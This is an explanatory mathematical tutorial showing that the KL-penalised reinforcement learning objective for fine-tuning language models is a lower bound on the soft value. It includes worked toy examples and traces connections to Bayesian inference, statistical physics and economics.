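# Why reward maximisation with a KL penalty is a lower bound on soft value

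## The fine-tuning objective and the terms needed to read it

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining. Later stages, called fine-tuning or post-training, adjust the model towards responses that people want. One of the main tools for this is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a stand-in for a human judge or a program scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more probable. The standard method maximises the score minus a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the version it started as. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this distance. The score minus the penalty is a lower bound on the soft value, which depends only on the scores, the starting model and the weight on the penalty.

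Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training into training on example answers, fine-tuning to human preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check supplies the score. The objective described here can be used for the last two, which differ in where the score comes from.

### A model as a distribution over responses

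Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. So for a fixed prompt, a model defines one probability distribution over all possible responses y, and we can ignore individual tokens in most of the mathematics. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) make the same simplification in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*.

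In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action. Here the action is the entire response. The policy π is the model being trained. The reference policy π0 is a frozen copy, usually of the model as it was before reinforcement learning began, and training starts from π = π0.

A toy case helps. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with these probabilities under the reference policy and these rewards:

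| Response | Probability under π0 | Reward r |
|---|---|---|
| A (vague) | 0.70 | 0 |
| B (correct) | 0.25 | 1 |
| C (correct and clear) | 0.05 | 2 |

The best response is also the rare one, which is the usual situation and the reason for training at all.

### Where the reward comes from

People are poor at giving text a consistent absolute score. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found this in early experiments and asked labellers to pick the best of four responses instead. They then fitted a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used pairs of summaries, and their version is the easiest to write down. The reward model's predicted probability that a person prefers y1 to y2 is

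σ(r(y1) − r(y2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

The difference in reward is the log odds of the preference. If C's reward is one point higher than B's, the model predicts that about 73% of judgements will favour C over B. If C's reward is two points higher than A's, it predicts that about 88% will favour C over A. Training adjusts the reward model to give high probability to the choices people made.

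That formula depends only on differences between rewards, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their rewards so that the reference summaries in their dataset averaged zero. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, did the same with answers their labellers had written. Such a shift adds the same constant to every policy's expected reward, so it doesn't change their ranking.

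The labels are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues had people rank four to nine responses to a prompt, and the labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A learned reward therefore contains errors. These matter when judging the penalty in practice, but they don't affect the algebra, which treats r as given.

### What reward alone does

Without a penalty, the objective is the expected reward, the average of r(y) over responses drawn from π. In the toy case, the reference policy's expected reward is 0.70 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.35. Moving one percentage point of probability from A to C raises the expected reward by 0.02, and moving it from B to C raises it by 0.01. The expected reward therefore reaches its maximum of 2 only when C has probability 1.

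The same argument works for any number of responses. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, and it equals that number only if every smaller number has weight zero. The optimum therefore puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward, which Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. They stress that this would happen even if r captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible sequence.

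In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with a reward of 1 for any text containing a chosen word and 0 for any other text. One of the words was "Paris", which appeared in about one in 2,000 of the original model's texts. Across 17 tasks of this general kind, training on reward alone reached the highest reward early, but it produced a very large divergence from GPT-2 and very little variety. In the samples for "Vampire", the model trained this way mostly repeated the word, and some of these strings appeared more than a thousand times each.

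Korbak's forum version of the argument, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, repeats the "Paris" example. The model ends up mentioning the city as often as it can, even though a second "Paris" earns no extra reward and there are infinitely many good sentences with only one.

The example differs slightly from the theorem because every text containing "Paris" ties for the highest reward. A model that writes varied, fluent text and always includes the word is therefore also optimal, with the same expected reward as a model that only repeats it. Which of the two training produces depends on incidental details of the procedure, and repeating the word is a very reliable way to include it.

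Ziegler and colleagues saw much the same with a reward for positive sentiment. Without a penalty, two separate continuations of one passage both began "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". When they replaced the penalty with a plain bonus for randomness, the continuations differed a little more from each other but were still gibberish.

### The penalised objective

The usual remedy is to maximise

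J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π0).

E_π[r(y)] is the expected reward from before. The penalty coefficient β is a positive number that sets how much reward a given amount of divergence must buy. The divergence itself is

KL(π‖π0) = E_π[log(π(y)/π0(y))],

the average, over responses drawn from the trained policy, of the log of how much more probable each response has become. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

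A policy that always gives response C raises C's probability from 0.05 to 1, so its divergence from π0 is ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. A policy that never gives C, and splits C's 5% between A and B in proportion to their probabilities under π0, has a divergence of only ln(1/0.95), or about 0.05 nats. KL divergence is therefore much larger for making a rare response common than for dropping it. It is infinite if π gives any probability to a response that was impossible under π0.

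Here is J for three policies, with a strong and a weak penalty:

| Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward | KL (nats) | J at β = 1 | J at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 (reference) | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| 0, 0, 1 (collapsed) | 2.00 | 3.00 | −1.00 | 1.70 |

At β = 1 the collapsed policy is worse than no training, and a modest shift towards C is better than both. At β = 0.1 the collapsed policy is easily the best of the three, so the penalty does not rule out collapse. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes the general point that with a weak penalty, or with correct answers that all earn the same reward, the distribution that maximises the penalised objective tends to be concentrated already. Imperfect optimisation can also cause collapse. When Khalifa and colleagues trained GPT-2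 with this kind of penalty to write "very positive" text, a single sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism made up 4,418 of 10,000 samples.

The penalty breaks the tie in the "Paris" example. Khalifa and colleagues show that, among all policies that mention the city every time, the one closest to the original model is the original model restricted to texts with "Paris" in them, with the probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. Every such text becomes 2,000 times as probable, so the policy's KL divergence from the original model is ln 2,000, or 7.6 nats. A policy that always writes one particular sentence containing "Paris" gets the same reward, but if that sentence had a probability of one in 10^20 under the original model, the divergence is about 46 nats.

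In practice, trainers include the penalty in the reward. Ziegler and colleagues, and later Stiennon and colleagues, score each sampled response as r(y) − β log(π(y)/π0(y)), whose average under π is J. The penalty is the sum of two terms. The first, β log π0(y), raises the score of text that is probable under the reference model. The second, −β log π(y), raises the score of responses that the trained model rarely gives, and its average under π is β times the entropy of π, a measure of how spread out the distribution is.

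### Log-sum-exp and Jensen's inequality

Two pieces of standard mathematics carry the link from J to the soft value. One is the log-sum-exp function, which takes a list of numbers and returns a softened version of their maximum:

β log Σ exp(r(y)/β).

Exponentials exaggerate differences, so the largest number dominates the sum, and the logarithm brings the total back to the original scale. For the rewards 0, 1 and 2, the result is ln(1 + 2.718 + 7.389) = 2.41 at β = 1 and 2.00 to two decimals at β = 0.1. The function is never below the true maximum and exceeds it by at most β ln n, where n is the length of the list, so it approaches the maximum as β shrinks. As β grows, the smaller rewards contribute more to the result.

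Replace the plain sum by an average under the reference policy and the result is the soft value,

V = β log E_π0[exp(r(y)/β)].

Because V uses an average instead of a sum, it cannot exceed the largest reward, and a response that π0 almost never gives adds little to V unless the response's reward is very large compared with β.

The other piece is Jensen's inequality for the logarithm: the log of an average is at least the average of the logs. For example, the average of 1 and 9 is 5, and ln 5 is 1.61, while their logs are 0 and 2.20, which average 1.10. The inequality holds because the logarithm rises more and more slowly, so a straight line between two points on its graph lies below the curve. It holds for any positive weights that sum to 1, and the two sides are equal only when all the numbers being averaged are the same.

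Jensen's inequality implies that the KL divergence is never negative. The negative of the divergence is the average under π of log(π0(y)/π(y)), which is at most the log of the average of π0(y)/π(y). That average is the total probability π0 gives to the responses π can produce, which is at most 1, so its log is at most zero. The divergence is zero only when π and π0 are equal. Single responses can still contribute negative terms to the sum, as A does in the middle row of the table above, where it has become less probable.

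### Where the penalty came from

The penalty was in use before it was applied to chatbots. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, borrowed it from KL control, a branch of control theory, to teach a pretrained melody model some rules of music theory. They wanted to preserve what the model had learned from data and keep its output varied, and they did not trust hand-written rewards to be complete. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, applied it to conversation, with rewards drawn from how people reacted in chat. They justified its two terms separately, the reference term because it keeps the choice of words realistic and the entropy term because it stops the model collapsing to a few repeated lines. Ziegler and colleagues also valued the entropy, and added that the penalty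 keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, labellers judged only style, so they also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons, the entropy and the validity of the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues gave only one, to "mitigate overoptimization of the reward model", which is when the score keeps rising after the responses have stopped improving.

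Over those six years the stated reasons narrowed from preserving a good model to keeping a fallible score from being exploited. The mathematics for a different account was already available. The melody paper contains a log-sum-exp formula for the best achievable value, and Ziegler and colleagues wrote down the form of the best policy. But these authors justified the term on practical grounds, and Lambert's textbook still classes it as regularisation, alongside other tools for controlling optimisation.

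Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the motivation for the KL penalty "is not widely understood", and they say in the forum version of their paper that it is not a hack. Several readers disagreed in the comments. One thought that staying close to the original distribution was a hack, and that developers who want variety should include it in the reward. In *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, Yun, Kim and colleagues complain that the objective lacks theoretical justification when people read it as a loss plus a regulariser.

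If the KL term is an added safeguard against bad rewards, then a perfect reward would make it unnecessary, β should shrink as reward models improve, and another measure of distance might work as well. If the term follows from a deeper objective, it belongs there even when the reward is perfect, and that objective determines the divergence, its direction and its coefficient, which is the same β that appears inside the soft value.

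## Deriving the bound step by step

The derivation starts from the soft value V and reaches the penalised objective J in five lines, only one of which is an inequality. The KL term arises from the derivation itself rather than being added as a penalty. The toy case is the same as before, except that response C now earns a reward of 3 instead of 2. The penalty coefficient β is 1 in every numerical example.

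### The soft value

Written out as a sum over responses,

V = β log Σ π0(y) exp(r(y)/β).

For the toy case at β = 1, the terms are:

| Response | π0 | r | exp(r) | π0 × exp(r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.700 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.680 |
| C | 0.05 | 3 | 20.086 | 1.004 |

The last column sums to 2.384. Most papers call this sum the partition function, Z, so V = β log Z, which here is ln 2.384 = 0.869. C has 5% of the probability under π0 but supplies 42% of Z. Even so, V is much closer to the reference policy's average reward, 0.40, than to the top reward, 3. V always lies between the average and top rewards, and Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Soft Policy Optimization* that changing β moves it from one towards the other.

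In reinforcement learning, "value" means the expected reward from a given position, and "soft" means that a log-sum-exp replaces the maximum in the ordinary theory. Usage of "soft value" varies between papers. In *Advantage Matching* (2026), every policy has a soft value, and V is the optimal one, the highest that any policy can reach. For a single response with a single reward, a policy's soft value in this sense is J(π). The derivation below shows that the log of the averaged exponentials is the highest J.

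The reference probabilities can also go inside the exponential, because π0(y) = exp(log π0(y)). This gives

V = β log Σ exp((r(y) + β log π0(y))/β),

which is an ordinary log-sum-exp, over trajectories, of r(y) + β log π0(y). A trajectory here is just a complete response. In the toy case the three numbers are −0.357 for A, −0.386 for B and 0.004 for C.

These numbers are also the J of the three policies that always give the same response. For example, a policy that always gives C has a reward of 3 and a KL divergence of ln 20 = 2.996, so its J is 0.004. V is a softened maximum of these three values. It must be at least the largest of them, 0.004, and can exceed it by at most ln 3, or 1.099. V comes close to that upper limit because the three values are nearly equal. If one were far above the others, V would barely exceed it, and the policy that always gives that response would be nearly optimal.

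Nobody can compute V for real text by adding up its terms, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens each. But J is an average over responses the model writes, so it can be estimated from a sample. This is the usual reason for working with a lower bound. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (Li, Nijkamp and colleagues, 2026) introduces its bound because Z is intractable.

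### From the soft value to the penalised objective

Take any policy π that gives every response some probability, and start from the definition:

V = β log Σ π0(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Multiply and divide each term by π(y):

V = β log Σ π(y) · [π0(y)/π(y)] exp(r(y)/β).

The sum is the same as before, but it is now an average under π, of the reweighted exponential [π0(y)/π(y)] exp(r(y)/β). Jensen's inequality then allows the log to move inside the average, at the cost of an inequality:

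V ≥ β Σ π(y) log{[π0(y)/π(y)] exp(r(y)/β)}.

The log of a product is a sum of logs, and β cancels from the reward term:

V ≥ Σ π(y) r(y) + β Σ π(y) log[π0(y)/π(y)].

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the KL divergence with its ratio upside down, which reverses the sign:

V ≥ E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π0) = J(π).

Korbak and colleagues go through the same steps in their appendix with β = 1, and Li and colleagues do so with a general β. Korbak and colleagues require every reward to be zero or negative, but only because they interpret exp(r) as a probability. The inequality holds without that condition, since adding a constant to every reward raises V and J by the same amount. (Their main text also speaks of minimising the bound. It should be maximising, as their appendix has it.)

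If a policy π gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the reweighted exponentials are 1.400, 2.265 and 5.021. Their average under π is 2.384, necessarily the same Z as before. Their logs are 0.336, 0.818 and 1.614, which average 0.736 under π. Computing J directly gives the same answer, an expected reward of 0.900 minus a divergence of 0.164. The bound therefore falls short of V by 0.132, which is the gap introduced by Jensen's inequality.

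The shortfall would vanish if the three reweighted exponentials were equal, but they run from 1.4 to 5.0, because the policy still gives A too often and C too rarely. For all of them to equal Z, the policy has to be

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z.

This is the target distribution. In the toy case, dividing the last column of the table by 2.384 gives its probabilities: 0.294, 0.285 and 0.421.

If a policy never gives some response, the second line omits that response's term, so V is strictly larger than the log of the remaining sum. In the extreme case where the policy always gives C, only C's term, 1.004, remains, and its log is 0.004. Jensen's inequality holds with equality here because there is only one number to average, so the whole shortfall of 0.864 comes from the missing terms for A and B.

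The first line involves only the reference policy, π0, because V is defined as an average over it. The second line averages over π instead, and the factor π0(y)/π(y) corrects for the change, as in importance sampling. This correction produces the KL term, which is the average log of the factor with the sign reversed. The term's coefficient is β because β already multiplies the log.

Korbak and colleagues say that this kind of argument explains where the penalty comes from, and it does, given V. But the derivation doesn't explain why V should average over π0, and that choice needs justifying as much as the penalty on departures from π0 does.

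### A uniform average gives an entropy bonus

Replacing π0 in the first line shows how much depends on it. Suppose there are n possible responses and V averages over them uniformly, with weight 1/n each. The same steps lead to a penalty of β KL(π‖uniform). The divergence from a uniform distribution is log n minus the entropy of π, so the bound becomes

E_π[r(y)] + β × entropy(π) − β log n.

The last term is a constant. Dropping it leaves the reward plus a bonus for randomness, which is the objective of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. *Advantage Matching* describes this objective as the special case of a uniform reference policy.

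In the toy case, averaging uniformly instead of under π0 raises V from 0.869 to 2.071, and the target distribution becomes 0.042, 0.114 and 0.844. C's share doubles from 42% to 84% because its low probability under π0 no longer reduces it.

An entropy bonus works very badly for text, though it may even look like an improvement when there are only three sensible responses. The 10^470 strings of 100 tokens have a maximum entropy of about 1,082 nats, and nearly all of them are gibberish. If 10^100 of them are fluent, a model that spreads itself evenly over the fluent ones has an entropy of 230 nats, so it loses 852 nats of bonus. At β = 1, fluent strings would need more than 852 extra points of reward to make up for that. It is therefore unsurprising that Ziegler and colleagues got gibberish from an entropy bonus.

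### The exact gap

Jensen's inequality puts V above J without saying how far above. For the exact distance, take the log of the target distribution. Since log Z = V/β,

log π*(y) = log π0(y) + r(y)/β − V/β.

Substitute this into the definition of the divergence from π to π*:

KL(π‖π*) = E_π[log π(y) − log π*(y)] = KL(π‖π0) − E_π[r(y)]/β + V/β.

Multiply by β and rearrange:

J(π) = V − β KL(π‖π*).

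Every step so far is an equality, so J(π) = V − β KL(π‖π*). Since a KL divergence is never negative, J is at most V. J equals V only when π = π*, where the divergence is zero, so the best policy is unique. Because V does not depend on π, raising J lowers β KL(π‖π*) by the same amount, which lets a trainer move towards π* without knowing Z.

Cohen and colleagues call this a "remarkable equation" and write that they had not found it in the literature on soft reinforcement learning. They also recognise it as the basic equation of variational inference, which approximates distributions that can't be computed exactly. Korbak and colleagues had come very close in 2022. They wrote that J is proportional to −KL(π‖π*), which is loose because it leaves out the constant V. Leaving out V doesn't affect training, but it removes the upper bound against which to judge a trained model's J.

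Many papers reach π* by calculus instead. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, maximises J with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device that here keeps the probabilities summing to 1. Setting the derivative to zero for each response gives the condition that

r(y) − β log(π(y)/π0(y))

must be the same for every y. This is the score that trainers already compute for each sampled response when they fold the penalty into the reward. If it were higher for C than for A, moving a little probability from A to C would raise J. At the optimum the common score is V itself:

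- A: 0 − ln(0.294/0.70) = 0.869
- B: 1 − ln(0.285/0.25) = 0.869
- C: 3 − ln(0.421/0.05) = 0.869

So B and C have higher rewards than A, but the KL term subtracts from their rewards because they have become more probable, and adds to A's because it has become less probable. Calculus alone finds only a stationary point, so Fan must also show that J is strictly concave to prove that this point is the unique maximum. The gap identity both identifies the point and shows that it is the unique maximum.

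V is an upper bound on J, not on expected reward. Li and colleagues describe β log Z as the "absolute theoretical ceiling of performance under the KL constraint", which is easy to misread as a limit on reward. The target distribution has an expected reward of 1.549, well above V, and the policy that always gives C has an expected reward of 3. But no policy's expected reward exceeds 0.869 after the KL penalty is subtracted.

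Some models also cannot reach the ceiling. The derivation lets π be any distribution, but a neural network with a fixed design can produce only some distributions, and Korbak and colleagues point out that π* may not be one of them. Suppose a model cannot distinguish B from C, so it can only raise or lower their probabilities together, in a fixed ratio of five to one. Its best policy is then 0.381, 0.516 and 0.103, with J = 0.609. The identity still holds, and the remaining gap of 0.260, which further training cannot close, is β times the divergence from that policy to π*.

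### The two divergences

The derivation uses two different KL divergences. The penalty, KL(π‖π0), measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, π0. KL(π‖π*) measures how far the policy still is from π*, and it equals the gap in the bound when β = 1.

| Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward | KL to π0 | J | KL to π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 (untouched) | 0.400 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.469 |
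| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.900 | 0.164 | 0.736 | 0.132 |
| 0.294, 0.285, 0.421 (target) | 1.549 | 0.680 | 0.869 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 (always C) | 3.000 | 2.996 | 0.004 | 0.864 |

In every row, the last two columns add up to V, up to rounding in the final digit. The original model has no penalty and scores 0.400, so training can raise the score by at most 0.469, whatever the optimisation method. The policy that always gives the best response scores only 0.004, less than the original model, even though its expected reward is more than seven times as high.

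The penalty is smallest, at 0, in the first row, where the policy has learned nothing. By the third row, the penalty has risen to 0.680 and the gap has shrunk from 0.469 to 0. Successful training therefore increases the divergence from π0, though the penalty limits how much.

The figures 0.469 and 0.680 are easy to confuse because both are KL divergences between π0 and π*. They differ because KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. The untouched model's gap is KL(π0‖π*), an average over the untouched model's outputs. The optimum's penalty is KL(π*‖π0), an average over the optimum's outputs.

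A third distribution brings another trap. Li and colleagues train their model to imitate a "teacher" q, which is the same network with written feedback added to its prompt and which stands in for π*. They split the gap as

KL(π‖π*) = KL(π‖q) + E_π[log(q(y)/π*(y))].

The split is correct, but the paper's proof that training never lowers J treats the second term as a constant while π changes. That term is an average over π, so it can change too. In the toy case, let q be the policy with probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and suppose π has already reached π*. Moving π to q reduces KL(π‖q) to zero but raises the gap from 0 to 0.132. Imitating the teacher is sure to help only when the teacher is π*.

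### When the optimum exists

The derivation so far has assumed the three conditions that Fan lists: β is positive, rewards have an upper limit, and π gives probability only to responses that π0 can also produce.

The last is the support condition, where a distribution's support is the set of responses with non-zero probability. A policy that breaks the condition has an infinite divergence, so its J is minus infinity and the bound is true but useless. The formula for π* always meets the condition because it multiplies π0(y) by a finite number, so a response with zero reference probability keeps zero probability however high its reward.

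Conversely, any response that π0 can produce has nonzero probability under π*, unless its reward is minus infinity. In the toy case, A has the lowest reward but still has a 29% probability under π*.

Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that language models usually give every token a probability above zero, so strictly speaking no response is out of reach, but the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small. That is still very different from zero. Suppose we add to the toy case a response D that π0 produces once in a million times. With a reward of 10, D gets 0.9% of the target distribution, and with a reward of 20 it gets 99.5%. If π0 never produced D, neither reward would make any difference. However, a training run of ordinary size may never sample D, and so may never measure its reward. For reasons like this, Zhao treats the theorem as an idealised calculation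 that explains the form of the objective.

The upper limit on rewards matters only when there are infinitely many responses. Suppose π0 writes a response of length n with probability 1/2^n, and the reward for it is n ln 2. Every term π0(y) exp(r(y)) then equals 1, so the sum diverges and V is infinite. A policy that chooses uniformly among the first N lengths has J = ln N. Raising N increases J without limit and makes the responses longer on average, so there is no best policy.

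*The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) gives a more exact requirement. V must be finite, and a policy can attain it only if the rewards also have a finite average size under π*. In practice, a cap on response length makes the number of possible responses finite, so any finite reward meets both conditions.

### Older names for the same result

This mathematics predates language models. Its oldest form is the Gibbs variational principle from statistical physics, named after the nineteenth-century physicist J. Willard Gibbs. *A Variational Approach to Sampling in Diffusion Processes* (Raginsky, 2024) states the principle in a form that is easy to apply here. Each state of a physical system has an energy, and there is a reference distribution over states. The free energy of any distribution is its average energy plus its KL divergence from the reference. Exactly one distribution minimises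 the free energy, and the minimum is −log of the reference average of exp(−energy). If the energy is −r(y)/β, the free energy is −J/β, its minimum is −V/β, and the minimising distribution is π*.

Physics textbooks more often use the version without a reference distribution. *Local Max-Entropy and Free Energy Principles, Belief Diffusions and their Singularities* (2023) gives it as average energy minus temperature times entropy, with a plain sum over states in the log. This is the uniform case above, apart from the constant log n. In physics, β is one over the temperature, whereas the β used in fine-tuning corresponds to the temperature itself.

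Probability theorists call the result the Donsker–Varadhan formula, after Monroe Donsker and S. R. S. Varadhan:

log E_π0[exp(h(y))] = the largest value, over all π, of E_π[h(y)] − KL(π‖π0).

Setting h = r/β and multiplying by β turns the formula into the claim that V is the highest possible J. Singh, Wongso and colleagues (2025) trace the formula's history in *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference*. The finite case, which is all that a language model with a length cap needs, was an exercise in Solomon Kullback's 1959 book. Statisticians usually credit the general case to a 1976 paper by Donsker and Varadhan, and Arnold Zellner rediscovered it in 1988. Cohen and colleagues could not find the equation in their own field, though it had been in print elsewhere for decades.

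Economists use it with the signs reversed. Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, considers a decision-maker who distrusts her own probabilities and allows for worse ones, at a price set by their KL divergence from hers. Her cautious valuation is

−β log E_π0[exp(−r(y)/β)],

the lowest value over all π of E_π[r(y)] + β KL(π‖π0). Hashidate's proof is the gap identity again: any other distribution exceeds the minimum by exactly β times its divergence from the minimising one. With the toy numbers the cautious valuation is 0.230, the plain average is 0.400 and the soft value is 0.869. Fine-tuning sits at the optimistic end because the trainer gets to choose π. *InFlow* (2026), a paper on planning seasonal energy storage, applies the formula both to the planner's choice of controls and to uncertainty about how the system will behave.

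The physics literature also has a companion result that bears on whether some other measure of distance would do as well as KL. *Regularity Properties and Pathologies of Position-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations* states the variational principle as a pair. The first half is the formula above. The second half runs the other way and recovers the divergence from the soft value:

β KL(π‖π0) = the largest value, over all reward functions r, of E_π[r(y)] − V.

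Here V changes with r. A policy's penalty is the most by which its expected reward can exceed the soft value, over all choices of rewards. In the toy case, the target distribution reaches this limit, since its expected reward exceeds V by 1.549 − 0.869 = 0.680, which equals its penalty. The policy that always gives C stays below its limit of 2.996, because its expected reward exceeds V by 2.131.

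The two halves together mean that V determines the penalty completely. Suppose another convex penalty (one whose value at a blend of two policies is never more than the same blend of its values at each) also had V as the highest achievable score for every reward function. By standard convex duality, it would have to equal β KL(π‖π0), apart from technicalities that arise only with infinitely many responses. A trainer can still use the reversed divergence KL(π0‖π), or KL(π‖π0) with a coefficient other than β, but the highest achievable score will then differ from V for some reward functions.

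## Deciding whether soft value is the right thing to maximise

Training can raise J towards the soft value V, but it cannot change V itself, because V does not depend on π. Maximising the formula for V by changing the distribution it averages over would produce the collapsed policy again. In the toy case, averaging exp(r) over a policy that always gives C yields a soft value of 3, the highest possible.

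The target distribution π*, where J equals V, therefore needs defending. The divergence, its direction and its coefficient follow from the formula for V, but the reward, the reference policy, β and the exponential are assumed. People defend these choices by treating the reward as evidence, β as the marginal value of a limited resource, or V as the value of a gamble.

### Reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues introduce a yes-or-no variable O, the optimality variable, and let the reward determine its probability. With a general β, their definition is

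p(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y)/β).

Bayes' rule then gives the distribution over responses, on the assumption that O = 1:

p(y | O = 1) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / p(O = 1).

The reference policy is the prior, the exponential is the likelihood, and the partition function Z is the denominator, which statisticians call the evidence. So the posterior is π*, and V is β times the log of the evidence. J is then the evidence lower bound from variational inference.

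This reading requires rewards of zero or less, because a positive reward gives a probability above 1. In the toy case, exp(3) is about 20. Subtracting 3 from every reward fixes this. The rewards become −3, −2 and 0, and the probabilities of O = 1 become 0.050, 0.135 and 1. The evidence is then 0.119, and its log is −2.131, exactly 3 below the old V. The posterior does not change. Subtracting 10 would work equally well, but the evidence would be about 0.0001. The size of the evidence is therefore not meaningful by itself, because it depends on the constant subtracted, and only the ratios between responses matter.

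Rejection sampling simulates the event. It draws a response from π0, always keeps it if it is C, keeps it 13.5% of the time if it is B and 5% of the time if it is A, and otherwise draws again. The responses it keeps follow π*, and each takes 8.4 draws on average.

But why should the probability be an exponential of the reward? Sometimes the answer is easy. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a reward that is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, so that exp(r) is a probability by construction and β should be 1. Most rewards are nothing of the kind. For these they call exponentiation the standard approach and mention alternatives, such as multiplying π0 by 0 for texts with a curse word and by 1 for the rest. (Their printed definition has the 0 and the 1 the wrong way round.)

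A stronger argument uses two requirements. The first is that the odds between two responses should depend only on their own reference probabilities and rewards, so that the target distribution is proportional to π0(y) f(r(y)) for some increasing function f. The second is that adding a constant to every reward should not change the target, since the zero of a learned reward is arbitrary. Then f(r1 + c)/f(r2 + c) must equal f(r1)/f(r2) for every c, and only exponentials satisfy this. The requirements don't determine the rate of the exponential, which β sets.

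When rewards are learned from comparisons, setting β = 1 makes the likelihood ratio equal to the odds of preference that the reward model predicts. For example, a reward difference of 3 means predicted odds of about 20 to 1 that a person prefers C to A, and at β = 1 the likelihood ratio is the same. At β = 0.1 it is the tenth power of that, as if ten independent judges had each supplied the same evidence. This seems to favour β = 1, but the odds that a person prefers C to A are not the odds that C is "optimal", which only the formula defines here.

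With a pass-or-fail checker, using the exponential adds no assumption. Only the ratio between the weights for passing and failing matters, and any ratio above 1 equals exp(1/β) for some β, so the only choice left is β. If the checker gives B and C a reward of 1 and A a reward of 0, the target passes 54% of the time at β = 1 and 99.99% of the time at β = 0.1.

The 2026 restatement by Fan drops the event. It describes π* as a "generalized Bayes update" in which exp(r/β) is a pseudo-likelihood, a weight used in place of a likelihood that need not be the probability of any observation, so rewards may be positive. Fan treats training on example answers and learning from examples in a prompt the same way, combining a reference model with a signal to get a posterior and then approximating that posterior. This is tidier than using the optimality variable, and it makes clear that the exponential is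 a choice.

### β as the price of divergence

A trainer with no interest in evidence can arrive at the same policy by maximising expected reward among policies whose divergence KL(π‖π0) is at most some budget. Enforcing the budget with a Lagrange multiplier β turns the problem into maximising J plus a constant.

Here is what different values of β buy in the toy case:

| β | Expected reward of π* | KL(π*‖π0) in nats | V |
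|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1.55 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 2.74 | 2.37 | 1.56 |

No policy with the same divergence as π* has a higher expected reward. Any policy's expected reward is J plus β times its divergence, and J is at most V. So at β = 1, a policy with a divergence of at most 0.68 nats can have an expected reward of at most 0.87 + 0.68 = 1.55, which π* achieves. Raising that divergence limit by 0.01 nats would raise the maximum expected reward by about 0.01, because β is the rate at which the maximum increases with the limit at that point.

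Early practice fits this account. *Lecture 10*, which accompanies Lambert's *RLHF Book*, recounts that the first work to apply the method to language models set a target divergence instead of fixing β. A controller raised β when the policy was too far from π0 and lowered it when the policy was too close. β is then whatever number meets this budget, and it would be strange to interpret it as the strength of some evidence. When one β serves all prompts, the budget applies to the average divergence across prompts, so the policy moves furthest on the prompts where divergence increases reward the most.

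In this account, the exponential follows from the optimisation, so we don't have to assume it. But V becomes an intermediate quantity that nobody wants for its own sake, and we need a reason to limit KL divergence in particular. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) gives one. KL divergence is large when the policy often takes an action that the base policy almost never takes, while more ordinary distances between the two sets of probabilities can stay small. For example, raising a response's probability from 25% to 75% gives a KL divergence of 0.55 nats if the other probabilities shrink in proportion. Raising another from one in a million to 50% moves almost the same amount of probability but gives 6.2 nats. This is a good reason to choose KL if the worry is behaviour that the base policy would hardly ever produce, but it doesn't determine how large the limit should be.

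### V as the value of a gamble

Economists use the term certainty equivalent for the sure amount that a person would accept in place of a gamble. Take an agent whose utility from a reward r is exp(r/β), and offer it one response drawn from π0. The sure reward c that it finds equally good satisfies

exp(c/β) = E_π0[exp(r(y)/β)],

so c = V. In the toy case this agent would refuse any sure reward below 0.869 in place of a draw that is worth only 0.40 on average. It likes risk. When β is large compared with the spread of the rewards, V is approximately the average reward plus the variance divided by 2β. The variance here is 0.54, so at β = 10 the approximation gives 0.427, and the exact figure is 0.429.

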